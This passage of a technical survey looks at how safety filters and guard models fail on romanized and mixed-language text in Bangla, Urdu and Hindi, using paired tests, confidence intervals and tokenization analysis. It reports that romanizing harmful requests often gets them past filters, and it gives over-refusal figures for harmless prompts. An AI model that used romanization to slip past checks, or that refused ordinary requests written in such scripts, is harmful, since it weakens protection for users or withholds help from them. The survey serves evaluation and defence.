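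A tester can compare each written form with standard script, using a stricter limit for treating a difference as real because more comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm. Different romanized spellings of the same request count as one request. Kabir and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by drawing requests at random, with replacement, and recomputing the results 1,000 times. A tester using this method should include all of a request's forms and spellings each time that request is drawn.

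### Why harmless requests belong in the test

Everything so far concerns harmful requests, and a filter can do well on those simply by blocking more of everything. Suppose a service receives 30,000 romanized messages, of which 150 are harmful and 29,850 harmless. The team can leave the filter's threshold where it is or lower it:

| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 15% |
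| False-positive rate | 1% | 4% |
| Harmful messages missed | 45 | about 23 |
| Harmless messages blocked | about 299 | 1,194 |
| Share of blocked messages that are harmful | 26% | 10% |

The lower threshold brings the miss rate down to 15%, the same as in standard script, so a paired test with only harmful requests might show no gap. But the filter is no better at telling harmful romanized messages from harmless ones. It now catches about 22 more harmful messages but also blocks about 900 more harmless ones, or roughly 40 for each additional harmful message caught. That might be reasonable if the harm is grave and the user can rephrase the message or ask for a review, but it would be absurd for mild insults.

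Refusing harmless requests in one written form hurts the people who write that way. Refusal rates for harmless requests can already be very uneven. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of South Asian languages, one version of Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, while some other models seldom refused harmless prompts. A test of romanized Punjabi that used only harmful prompts might have made a model like this look very safe.

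As with the detector for romanized text, a small error in the measured false-positive rate matters a lot, because one percentage point is about 299 messages here. If the filter blocks four of 400 harmless test requests, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%, or between about 90 and 750 wrongly blocked messages. A few hundred harmless requests are enough to detect a rise from 1% to 4%, but not a smaller rise that would still affect hundreds of people.

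### When to call the gap closed

Before the final test, a team should fix its thresholds and decide how large a difference it can tolerate. It should then call the gap closed only if all of these conditions hold, on requests that it used neither for training nor for choosing a threshold:

- The miss rate in each other written form is no more than the agreed margin above the miss rate in standard script, even at the upper end of the confidence interval.
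- The false-positive rate in each form is also within an agreed margin of the rate in standard script, and the repair hasn't raised it noticeably.
- Neither error rate has become worse in standard script. A filter that misses 30% in both forms has no gap either.
- The results also hold for versions that people wrote, with their own spellings.

The confidence interval matters because a test can fail to detect a gap that exists. Suppose that after a repair, 22 of the 400 requests go from caught to missed when romanized and 14 go from missed to caught. McNemar's statistic is (8 − 1)² / 36 = 1.4, well below the threshold of 3.84, but this doesn't show that the gap has disappeared. The measured gap is 2 points, with an interval from about −1 to 5. A team that tolerates a gap of 5 points could barely accept this result, while one that tolerates only 3 would need around 3,400 requests to narrow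 the interval to 1 point either side of the estimate.

To compare a filter before and after a repair, the team can set each version's threshold so that both wrongly block the same share of harmless romanized messages, say 1%. If the new version then misses fewer harmful romanized messages, it has become better at distinguishing harmful from harmless ones. If it misses just as many, any improvement measured before the thresholds were set this way came from a difference in threshold.

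### Replies that are neither refusals nor help

A filter's verdicts are easy to count. Testing a whole chat system also requires judging the model's replies, which may include confused responses.

The Cohere Labs team gave harmful mixed-language prompts to Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model. The model often answered in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a text to translate or produced something incoherent, so the team added "confused" to the categories its automatic judge could choose from. A scorer with only "safe" and "unsafe" would have labeled 96% of the replies safe, although the model refused only 66% of the prompts and about 30% of its replies were confused.

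The difference matters because a later version of the model may understand these prompts. If it then refused them all, the 96% would turn out to be right. If it complied with them all, the share of harmful replies would rise from 4% to 34%. Cohere Labs says there is no way yet to predict which will happen. The post describes unfinished work and doesn't give the number of prompts, so the exact percentages matter less than the problem they illustrate.

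In an even clearer example, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave a model from the Qwen family 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a major West African language (*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*). By the usual measure, the model refused every one. But 96.2% of the refusals were in poor Hausa, and the model often failed to engage with the prompt. It wrongly refused only 9.6% of 200 harmless prompts, so its false-refusal rate looked acceptable too. Only a separate helpfulness score revealed the problem. The model scored 0.256 on a scale where 1 means full help with every harmless prompt and a partly helpful reply earns half a point.

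Scorers can also count a confused reply as compliance. Hassan and Hossain's automatic rules, for example, count an attack as successful whenever the reply contains no refusal phrase. The same confused reply can therefore make romanized text look safer in one study and more dangerous in another.

A tester should count refusals, harmful help and confused replies separately for each written form. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts in standard script and helps with 20%. When the prompts are romanized, it refuses 50%, helps with 10% and gives confused replies to 40%. The share of harmful replies halved overall, but among replies that weren't confused, it fell only from 20% to 17%.

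Bilingual readers should check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions, because finer categories are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with human readers on 93% to 97% of replies when the choice was only between safe and unsafe. Kabir and colleagues used two automatic judges to assess whether each reply was appropriate for the type of prompt, and the judges agreed with each other on 82% of replies.

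### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

The overall success rate can also mislead, because it doesn't show why results differ between languages. If a model gives more harmful replies in Bengali than in English, its safeguards may be weaker in Bengali, the language may cause trouble for all models, or a few prompts may have changed in translation.

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each question at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models take the place of the students and the prompts take the place of the questions. A safe reply counts as a right answer. The formula is:

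P(safe) = σ( α<sub>i</sub> × [ (θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jL</sub>) − (β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub> + τ<sub>iL</sub>) ] )

The probability of a safe reply depends on how far the model's robustness in a language exceeds the prompt's difficulty in that language.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ<sub>j</sub> | General robustness of model *j* |
| δ<sub>jL</sub> | How much more or less robust model *j* is in language *L* |
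| β<sub>i</sub> | Difficulty of prompt *i* in English |
| γ<sub>L</sub> | Difficulty that language *L* adds to every prompt |
| τ<sub>iL</sub> | Extra difficulty of prompt *i* in language *L* |
| α<sub>i</sub> | How sharply prompt *i* separates robust models from weak ones |
| σ | The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which turns any number into a probability |

Suppose a model's robustness is 2, a prompt's difficulty in English is 0 and α is 1. The other three terms are zero in English, the reference language, so the probability of a safe reply is σ(2), or 88%. If the model is 0.5 less robust in Bengali and Bengali adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the probability falls to σ(1.5 − 0.5) = σ(1), or 73%. If this prompt is a further 1 point harder in Bengali, perhaps because of a clumsy translation, the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%.

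The estimates come from 1.9 million replies by 61 model configurations in ten languages. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how random its replies are. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe replies most often in English, whereas earlier research found more unsafe replies in other languages. The 22 were all 16 configurations of Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 of Claude. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

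Failure to understand the prompt seems to explain little of the pattern in Grok's replies. A model that can't read Bengali can't help with a harmful request in it, but Zhang and colleagues found that only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed such a failure. Correcting for them changed the rate of unsafe replies by less than one point. They have no full explanation for the pattern. It appeared again on a second benchmark, in 22 of 53 configurations, although fewer of these were from Grok and eight were from GPT models. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so the 22 represent a few model families rather than 22 independent cases.

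These results concern languages and chat models, but they suggest that a test of written forms shouldn't assume standard script is always safer. It should therefore use a method like McNemar's test, which can detect a difference in either direction. The formula could also be adapted by letting *L* stand for a written form and using standard script as the reference.

However, the model needs results from many filters. With only one, nobody can tell whether romanized text is hard for filters in general (a higher γ) or this filter is unusually bad at it (a lower δ), because both have the same effect. Even with many filters, adding 1 to a language's difficulty and subtracting 1 from every prompt's extra difficulty in that language would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by selecting 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all ten languages and keeping their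 extra difficulty close to zero.

The paired comparison is therefore enough for checking a single filter. A tester with results from a dozen filters can use the formula to find requests that are unexpectedly hard in one form for all of them, and send those back to the native speakers. Among the 50 most extreme values of τ, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, including the one about warming up a car.

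## What tests of existing filters and models have found

Kabir and colleagues tested existing systems on Bangla with a design close to the paired test described above. They set aside 2,049 prompts and put each one into Bangla script, Latin letters and a code-switched version. The prompts have four levels of risk:

| Level | Meaning | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No harmful request | 698 |
| Offensive | Insults or discriminatory remarks, without a request for harmful help | 314 |
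| Harmful | Request for help that carries a low or medium risk | 538 |
| Severe | Request for help that carries a high risk | 499 |

A translation model, instructed to change only the script, produced the romanized versions. For the code-switched versions, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu words in their own scripts and left the rest in Bangla script. The test therefore has no prompts that are both romanized and code-switched, although many people write that way.

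### Miss rates for Bangla

Six general-purpose language models assigned each prompt to one of the four levels, while three guard models classified each prompt only as safe or unsafe. The guard models were PolyGuard, which Kumar and colleagues trained partly on public chat logs; IndicGuard, which covers ten Indian languages including Bangla; and Meta's Llama Guard 3. In the table below, a miss is any Offensive, Harmful or Severe prompt that the system classified as safe.

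| System | Bangla script | Code-switched | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| TigerLLM | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| **Average of the six general models** | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
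| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

On average, code-switching raised the general models' miss rate by 2 percentage points and romanization raised it by 16. The effect varied widely between models. Gemma 4's miss rate hardly changed, while Command A+ labeled almost nine in ten romanized unsafe prompts as safe. Models specialized in the language also missed more. The miss rate of TigerLLM, a Bangla model, rose by 20 points, and IndicGuard's more than doubled.

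Llama Guard 3 seems to be the exception, since it missed fewer unsafe prompts in romanized form than in Bangla script, but it also flagged 19.8% of the safe romanized prompts, compared with 1.0% in Bangla script. With romanized text, it caught about 74 more unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 131 more safe ones. All but 122 of the safe prompts are product complaints, so at least 16 of its roughly 138 false alarms on romanized text must have been product complaints.

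One way to account for both kinds of error is to subtract the share of safe prompts a guard flags from the share of unsafe prompts it flags. A guard that flagged prompts at random would score about zero.

| Guard model | Written form | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | Bangla script | 67.3% | 2.3% | 65.0 |
| PolyGuard | Romanized | 39.6% | 5.6% | 34.0 |
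| IndicGuard | Bangla script | 69.7% | 10.6% | 59.1 |
| IndicGuard | Romanized | 37.1% | 4.7% | 32.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Bangla script | 42.7% | 1.0% | 41.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Romanized | 48.2% | 19.8% | 28.4 |

All three guards were worse at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones when the prompts were romanized. IndicGuard flagged fewer prompts of both kinds, Llama Guard 3 flagged more of both, and PolyGuard missed more unsafe prompts and flagged more safe ones.

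The miss rates also depend on what counts as unsafe. Kabir and colleagues count offensive prompts as unsafe, although they think an assistant should normally give a useful answer to them. An operator who doesn't want to block such prompts wouldn't count letting them through as a miss. But the gap remains for Severe prompts alone. PolyGuard's miss rate on these rose from 16.2% in Bangla script to 44.5% in romanized text, and IndicGuard's rose from 16.4% to 51.5%. Llama Guard 3's was about 37% in both scripts, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the less serious levels.

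The study's main weakness is that nobody checked the romanized and code-switched prompts by hand. If the translation model garbled a request, a filter may have been right to pass it. Gemma 4's results suggest that this didn't happen often, because frequent garbling should have raised its miss rate too. This isn't conclusive, since the translation model is itself based on Gemma and may produce spellings that Gemma 4 can process easily. But IndicGuard is also based on Gemma, and it did badly on the same spellings.

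The code-switched prompts are less realistic than the romanized ones. The program replaced words at random from those it could match with a translation, so many of the sentences are ungrammatical. We might expect such sentences to confuse a model, which makes the small effect of mixing more surprising. The effect was about the same whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu.

Most of the unsafe prompts are translations or adaptations of English ones, but 108 are based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. The six models gave these the correct level only 9.0% of the time in Bangla script and 6.8% of the time in Latin letters. Romanization made little difference because the models were already doing so badly. An operator who looked only at the gap between the scripts would overlook the larger problem that the models rarely recognize local kinds of harm in either script.

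### Why harmful compliance barely changed

The same six models also answered the unsafe prompts as assistants, without a filter. On Harmful and Severe prompts, their average compliance rate was slightly lower in romanized text (34.0%) than in Bangla script (35.8%) or the code-switched version (36.6%), although we might expect a model that fails to recognize romanized requests as harmful to comply with more of them.

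The average stayed almost the same because two large decreases offset four increases:

| Model | Bangla script | Romanized | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | +8.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | +5.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | +3.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | +3.3 |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | −14.2 |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | −17.9 |

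The first four models complied with 36% of the requests in Bangla script and 41% of the romanized ones. The last two also complied with 36% of the requests in Bangla script, but with 20% of the romanized ones.

Command A+ and TigerLLM probably complied less often with romanized prompts because they understood them less well. The best evidence comes from the Offensive prompts, which usually call for a helpful answer. Command A+ responded appropriately to 71.0% of them in Bangla script but only 25.2% in romanized form, and TigerLLM's rate fell from 75.8% to 32.8%. The other four models' rates changed by less than 4 percentage points.

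Increased caution alone probably does not explain the results for Command A+, one of the two models. A more cautious model should have refused more of the Harmful and Severe requests, which would have raised its share of appropriate responses to them, but Command A+'s share fell from about 81% to 69%. The model complied with only 17.8% of the romanized requests, so at least 13% of its replies were neither compliant nor appropriate. These may have been confused responses.

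A rough calculation suggests that these two models' safeguards may also have become weaker. It assumes that the fall in appropriate replies to Offensive prompts came entirely from misunderstanding, and that the models misunderstood Harmful and Severe prompts just as often. Command A+ would then have understood about 35% as many prompts in romanized Bangla as in Bangla script. To comply with 17.8% of all romanized requests, it must have complied with about half of those it understood, up from 32% in Bangla script. The same calculation for TigerLLM also gives about half, up from 40%. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, but the low compliance rates don't show that these models are safer with romanized prompts.

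The other four models give more direct evidence of a problem. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, refused to write misinformation about a political candidate when the request was in Bangla script but wrote it when the request was in Latin letters, so it evidently understood both versions.

The compliance rates need some caution because the two automatic judges agreed on whether a reply complied only 48.2% of the time, and a third model settled their disagreements. The final labels also overlap. In Bangla script, the models complied with 35.8% of the Harmful and Severe requests on average but responded appropriately to about 78% of them. These add up to about 114%, so at least 14% of the replies must count as both, as a reply that redirects the user to something safe might. The true rate of harmful help is therefore lower than the table suggests, and Kabir and colleagues treat appropriate responses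 as the more reliable measure. Across all the unsafe prompts, the average rate of appropriate responses fell from 78.3% in Bangla script to 77.0% in the code-switched version and 68.0% in romanized text.

### Mixed prompts compared with English and with translations

Kabir and colleagues compared code-switched Bangla with ordinary Bangla. Kumar and colleagues compared mixed prompts with English and, for one of their two datasets, also with full translations. They report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. A perfect filter has an F1 of 100.

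The first dataset, CSRT, contains harmful prompts from research on attacks, in English and in versions that each mix several languages. The second, Aegis, contains harmful and harmless prompts in English, translated and mixed-language versions. The table shows five of the eleven systems tested.

| System | CSRT, English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
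| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 82.8 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Google's moderation service | 83.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |

MD-Judge, trained mostly on English, saw its score on CSRT fall from 91 to 50 when the prompts mixed languages. Llama Guard 3, which supports several languages, scored about 80 on both mixed and unmixed prompts.

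These scores are easier to interpret as recall. If every prompt in a dataset is harmful, precision is 100% and recall can be calculated from F1:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. An F1 of 0.912 gives a recall of 0.84, and an F1 of 0.50 gives a recall of 0.33. On this assumption, MD-Judge missed about 16% of the English prompts and 67% of the mixed ones, while Llama Guard 3 missed about a third of both. Llama Guard 3 was more consistent, but in English it was the worse filter of the two. These are approximations because Kumar and colleagues labeled the prompts automatically and some may count as harmless.

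With few or no harmless prompts, CSRT also tells us little about false alarms.

The Aegis results make mixing look much less harmful. Ten of the eleven systems did better on the mixed prompts than on the fully translated ones, and the exception, Google's service, was less than a point worse. MD-Judge scored 42.5 on the translated prompts and 74.1 on the mixed ones. This is probably because mixed prompts still contain some English, which most of these systems handle best. Without the results for fully translated prompts, someone comparing the English and mixed prompts would conclude that mixing languages causes the problem.

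An earlier study contains signs of the same pattern. In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested four guard models on harmful prompts in English, in other languages and in mixed form. MD-Judge scored 92.3, 37.1 and 49.6. All four guards scored lower on mixed prompts than on English ones, and the paper emphasizes this drop. But three of the four did at least as well on mixed prompts as on prompts in other languages, although for Llama Guard 2 the difference was only 0.1. The guards are now old, and the study is mainly of interest as an early systematic comparison.

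Kabir and colleagues grouped their code-switched prompts by the share of words that the program had replaced. In every group, the general models' accuracy was between 1.5 and 2 points lower than for the same prompts in Bangla script. There was no sign that heavier mixing made detection worse, as it should if mixing itself were the problem. But the groups ranged only from somewhat below 38% to somewhat above 46%, so the test couldn't show the effect of replacing one word in ten or nine in ten.

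*Indi-RomCoM* tested 19 models on seven tasks in romanized Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, each mixed with English at three levels. Across all the tasks, accuracy fell for nearly all the models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% at the highest level of mixing, and the smallest Mistral model lost 17.5 points. Detecting toxic text was one of the two tasks with the lowest accuracy.

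The toxicity prompts can't show whether the amount of mixing matters. The three levels were meant to replace 25%, 50% and 75% of the words that could be switched, but on the benchmark's own index of how many English words were replaced by Indian-language ones, the toxicity prompts scored 85%, 81% and 98%. Even the lowest level was mostly a romanized Indian language with a little English. The prompts also differ from the English ones in language, script and mixing all at once, so the low accuracy can't be attributed to any one of these.

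### Distress and threats in Roman Urdu

Most of the studies so far concern requests for harmful help, but Jamil and Rafi tested whether models detect signs of danger in what a person writes. Their 400 messages are split equally among passive suicidal ideation (such as indirect hints that someone no longer wants to live), psychological distress, threats, and coercion or manipulation. They gave seven models each message in English, in Roman Urdu mixed with English, and in Roman Urdu alone, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether it contained any safety-relevant risk.

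The results for passive suicidal ideation were the most worrying. The table shows recall, the share of these messages that each model caught:

| Model | English | Mixed Roman Urdu | Roman Urdu without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 96% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 81% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 78% | 86% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 97% | 69% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 96% | 62% | 79% |
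| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 59% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 30% | 53% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 81 of the 100 messages in English, 30 in Roman Urdu mixed with English and 53 in Roman Urdu alone. All seven models did worst on the mixed version. With 100 messages in each version, the smaller differences are uncertain, but Haiku's fall from 81 to 30 is far too large to be chance.

The overall results are much less clear. In Jamil and Rafi's own figures, averaged over the four categories, three of the seven models had higher recall on Roman Urdu without English than on English. This contradicts their statement that recall was consistently lower in Roman Urdu across all the models. Recall rose from 53% in English to 57% in Roman Urdu for GPT-4o, from 72% to 80% for GPT-4o Mini, and from 72% to 73% for the Grok model with reasoning. GPT-4o Mini also had higher recall on the mixed version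 than on English, at 76%.

Jamil and Rafi treat a difference as statistically clear when the two confidence intervals don't overlap. By that standard, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Grok model without reasoning showed a clear overall decline. The standard is rather strict for paired data like these, where the same messages appear in each form. McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing, might have found more differences.

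The overall averages also combine very different kinds of message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 91% of the suicidal messages in English but only 45% of all messages, so its average for the other three categories must have been about 30%. Some of those messages are so mild that "no" seems a reasonable answer. One example of manipulation says only that a person presents disagreement as unnecessary drama. Models that call this message harmless in English aren't necessarily failing, and changes in their answers across written forms may be weak evidence about safety.

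Since every message in the benchmark is supposed to be risky, we also can't tell why GPT-4o Mini improved. It may have become better at detecting risk, or it may simply answer "yes" more often to messages in Roman Urdu, much as Llama Guard 3 flagged more romanized Bangla of every kind. Testing it on harmless messages would distinguish between these explanations. It would also measure false alarms, which matter because a crisis service that reacts to every complaint about exams or traffic would soon become useless.

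Finally, the benchmark has no version in Urdu script. It shows that models detect suicidal ideation less well in Roman Urdu than in English, but not whether detection would improve if users wrote in Urdu script. When a model misses suicidal ideation in Roman Urdu, the cause could be the Latin letters, or the model could be worse at recognizing indirect expressions of despair in Urdu generally.

### Evidence for a small or reversed gap

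Rastogi and colleagues' comparison is useful because people wrote the mixed-language prompts. Students in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures, using any languages they chose. The researchers then translated the non-English parts of the mixed prompts into English and ran both versions through two filters, ShieldGemma and the toxicity scorer Perspective API.

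| Verdicts on the two versions | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe only when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English and 4.90% in mixed form, a net difference of about half a point. For Perspective API, the net difference was 0.3 points. The paper emphasizes the prompts that a filter flagged in English but missed when mixed. For ShieldGemma, these were 2.13% of all prompts, or 39% of those it flagged in English. They were largely offset by the 1.57% of prompts that it flagged only in mixed form.

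Differences this small might be due to chance. McNemar's statistic would reach the usual significance threshold of 3.84 only with about 4,900 prompts for ShieldGemma and about 44,000 for Perspective API. The latter is more than twice the number of different prompts in the collection.

It's also unclear which verdicts were right. In one example, ShieldGemma or Perspective API flagged a prompt about a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope, but accepted it with the English word, which looks like a false alarm. In another, a prompt offensive to Muslims passed with the word "masjid" but not with "mosque", which looks like a miss. Without human judgments of all the prompts, we can't tell the false alarms from the misses. The organizers had also encouraged students to write prompts that sound innocent but produce a harmful picture, so a text filter might reasonably accept most of them in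 either form. The results suggest that natural mixing has little net effect on how often these two filters flag such prompts, but they provide little evidence about openly harmful requests.

A study of Urdu hate speech found something closer to the opposite pattern. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift compared five models' verdicts on posts with their verdicts on English translations of those posts. For all five models, the verdicts differed most often for posts in Nastaliq, the style of Arabic script in which Urdu is normally printed, and least often for a dataset of Roman Urdu and another of Roman Urdu mixed with English.

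Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the result suggestive, and the test has several limitations. The posts in the different scripts aren't paired and come from different datasets, so the Roman Urdu posts may simply be easier to classify. The Roman Urdu dataset also has only two labels (hateful or normal), while most of the Nastaliq ones have three. The mixed dataset was originally labeled for emotions, and the researchers converted those labels into categories of harm. A stable verdict can also be wrong, since a model that labels every post normal would always give the same verdict.

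*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a benchmark of attacks in South Asian languages, also points in this direction. According to Kabir and colleagues, it found that attacks succeeded less often with romanized or mixed prompts when the model had to reply in a fixed machine-readable format. This finding is about how models respond to prompts, so it doesn't directly show whether a filter would catch them. The reply format may also have affected the result, because models may behave differently when they can write freely.

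### What could reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement comes from studies using different baselines. On the Aegis dataset, MD-Judge did 9 points worse on mixed prompts than on English ones, but 32 points better than on translations. The comparison with English helps show whether all users get the same protection. Testing whether a filter fails because of the written form requires a comparison with the same language in standard script. Kabir and colleagues made that comparison, but Jamil and Rafi didn't.

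Testing a model's verdicts and testing its replies can also lead to opposite conclusions about the effect of romanization. Romanization raised Command A+'s miss rate as a filter from 49% to 88%, but reduced its harmful compliance from 32% to 18%. Failure to understand romanized text would explain both changes. It could also explain the lower success of attacks in *IndicJR*, although only an analysis of the replies could confirm this.

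The tests also differ in what they count as "mixed." In the Bangla test, most of the words in a mixed prompt were in Bangla script, so a filter that works in Bangla could recognize much of the sentence. The mixed Roman Urdu messages are entirely in Latin letters. This may help explain why mixing hurt performance only a little in the Bangla test but a lot on the suicidal messages in Roman Urdu.

But it doesn't explain why the models caught more of the suicidal messages when they were written in Roman Urdu without English. If English words make a prompt easier to recognize, as the Aegis results suggest, the mixed messages should have been easier to catch. Perhaps the unmixed versions replace casual English with rather formal Urdu, which may make the distress more explicit. The models may also classify a sentence with a casual English verb as less serious. Testing these explanations would require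 versions of each message that differ by only one or two words.

The type of harm probably matters too. An openly dangerous request usually contains words that reveal its subject, and a filter may detect one of them even if it misclassifies the rest. An indirect hint of suicidal thinking may depend on the tone of the whole sentence, which would fit the unusually large losses for passive suicidal ideation. But the Bangla guards also missed many more Severe requests after romanization, so explicit harm can go undetected as well.

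The size of the romanization gap is also uncertain for text that people actually type. Only the Bangla study compared romanized text with standard script on the same requests, and it used a program to romanize them. Real users vary their spelling more, which could widen the gap, but they may also use informal spellings that appear often in models' training data, which could narrow it.

Even if researchers settled all of this, no average would apply to every system. The same romanized prompts raised Gemma 4's miss rate by less than 2 points and Command A+'s by 39, so operators have to test the filter they use.

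## Why filters miss the same request in another written form

Gemma 4 and Command A+ had very different results on the same romanized Bangla prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the gap. A filter splits a message into pieces, turns the pieces into numbers that represent the message, and computes a score from those numbers. It may miss a romanized request because the pieces are unfamiliar, because the numbers differ from those for the same request in standard script, or because its safety training didn't include such text. Romanization may also remove information before the filter receives the message.

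### How a filter splits words into pieces

A tokenizer is a program that divides text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. One common way to build its vocabulary is to start with single characters and count which neighboring pairs occur most often in a large collection of text. The program joins the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words stay in several pieces.

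The Hindi word for "meeting" might split like this (the splits are invented, and real ones differ between tokenizers):

| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| बैठक | बैठ + क |
| baithak | ba + ith + ak |
| bethak | beth + ak |

The first Devanagari token is the stem of the verb "to sit", so it carries some of the word's meaning. The two romanized spellings share only the ending "ak", and "beth" looks like an English name. Training a filter on one spelling may therefore not help it much with the other.

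People often say that filters miss romanized text because it breaks into more pieces. *5-DIALECTS-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this claim, although it covers translation and other language tasks, not safety. Models translated conversational Bangla sentences, in five regional dialects and the standard language, into English. Each sentence came in both Bangla script and Latin letters. The translation scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

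| Model | Tokens per character, Bangla script | Tokens per character, romanized | Translation score, Bangla script | Translation score, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.40 | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.15 | 0.42 | 16.2 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.37 | 38.4 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 31.9 | 21.1 |

Llama can use more than one token per character because computers usually store a Bangla letter as three bytes, and a tokenizer can split an unfamiliar letter into its bytes. On average, Llama used only about a third as many tokens for a romanized sentence as for the same sentence in Bangla script, yet it translated the romanized version much worse. Gemma used about the same number of tokens for both versions, and its translation score was still a third lower for the romanized one. A higher token count therefore can't be the general explanation for why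 models do worse on romanized text.

How a sentence splits into tokens may still matter. After giving four models extra training on translation, Jawad and colleagues found that romanization hurt translation more for sentences whose token count was high relative to the Bangla-script version. But unusual words could cause both the extra tokens and the poor translation. The figures also need caution, because all four models scored exactly 12.0 BLEU points lower on romanized text after this training, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

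Whether a model already knows the word pieces (tokens) from other text seems to matter more than how many there are. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained 16 language models from scratch on text in its original script, in phonetic symbols, in Latin letters or in a cipher. The cipher shifted every Latin letter by a fixed number of places, which differed by language, so it kept the alphabet of the romanized text but destroyed the meaningful word pieces that languages share. Romanized text gave the best results in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the paper attributes this largely to longer tokens shared with languages the model already knew. Latin letters are therefore no handicap in themselves, but these models saw romanized text throughout their training, which most safety filters did not.

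*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that, across seven languages, the number of bytes per character didn't predict how often tool-using models accepted harmful requests. Seven languages are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and bytes are only a rough substitute for tokens. However, when Hindi and Chinese requests were romanized, four proprietary models accepted more of the harmful ones, even though each Latin letter takes fewer bytes.

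### Where a message lands in the filter's internal space

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates these lists over many layers, so that each list reflects the surrounding words. We can treat the final numbers as the coordinates of a point. A classifier works when the points for harmful messages lie on one side of a boundary and those for harmless messages lie on the other. If the point for a romanized request is close to the point for its standard-script version, the filter can label the request correctly even if its training data included no romanized text.

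If the space were a single line, harmful requests in standard script might lie around 8 and harmless ones around 2, and the filter would learn a boundary at 5. If romanization moved everything down by 4, harmful requests would lie around 4 and harmless ones around −2. The filter would then miss most harmful requests, but a boundary at 1 would separate the two groups again. If both groups instead landed around 4, no boundary could separate them.

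The guard models in the Bangla test seem to have had both problems. IndicGuard flagged romanized text less often and Llama Guard 3 flagged it more often, as we would expect if romanization moved the prompts in opposite directions in the two models. Since both models also became worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones, a separate threshold for romanized text would probably recover only part of the loss.

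There is good evidence that script affects a model's internal representations. Jayakumar and colleagues cite research showing that a simple linear boundary can separate the representations of tokens in different scripts almost perfectly. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for units that respond mainly to one language in four Llama and Gemma models. A unit here is a single artificial neuron or a feature extracted from many neurons. They then compared the units for the same sentences in their original script and in Latin letters, using this measure of overlap:

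overlap = units in both sets / units in at least one set

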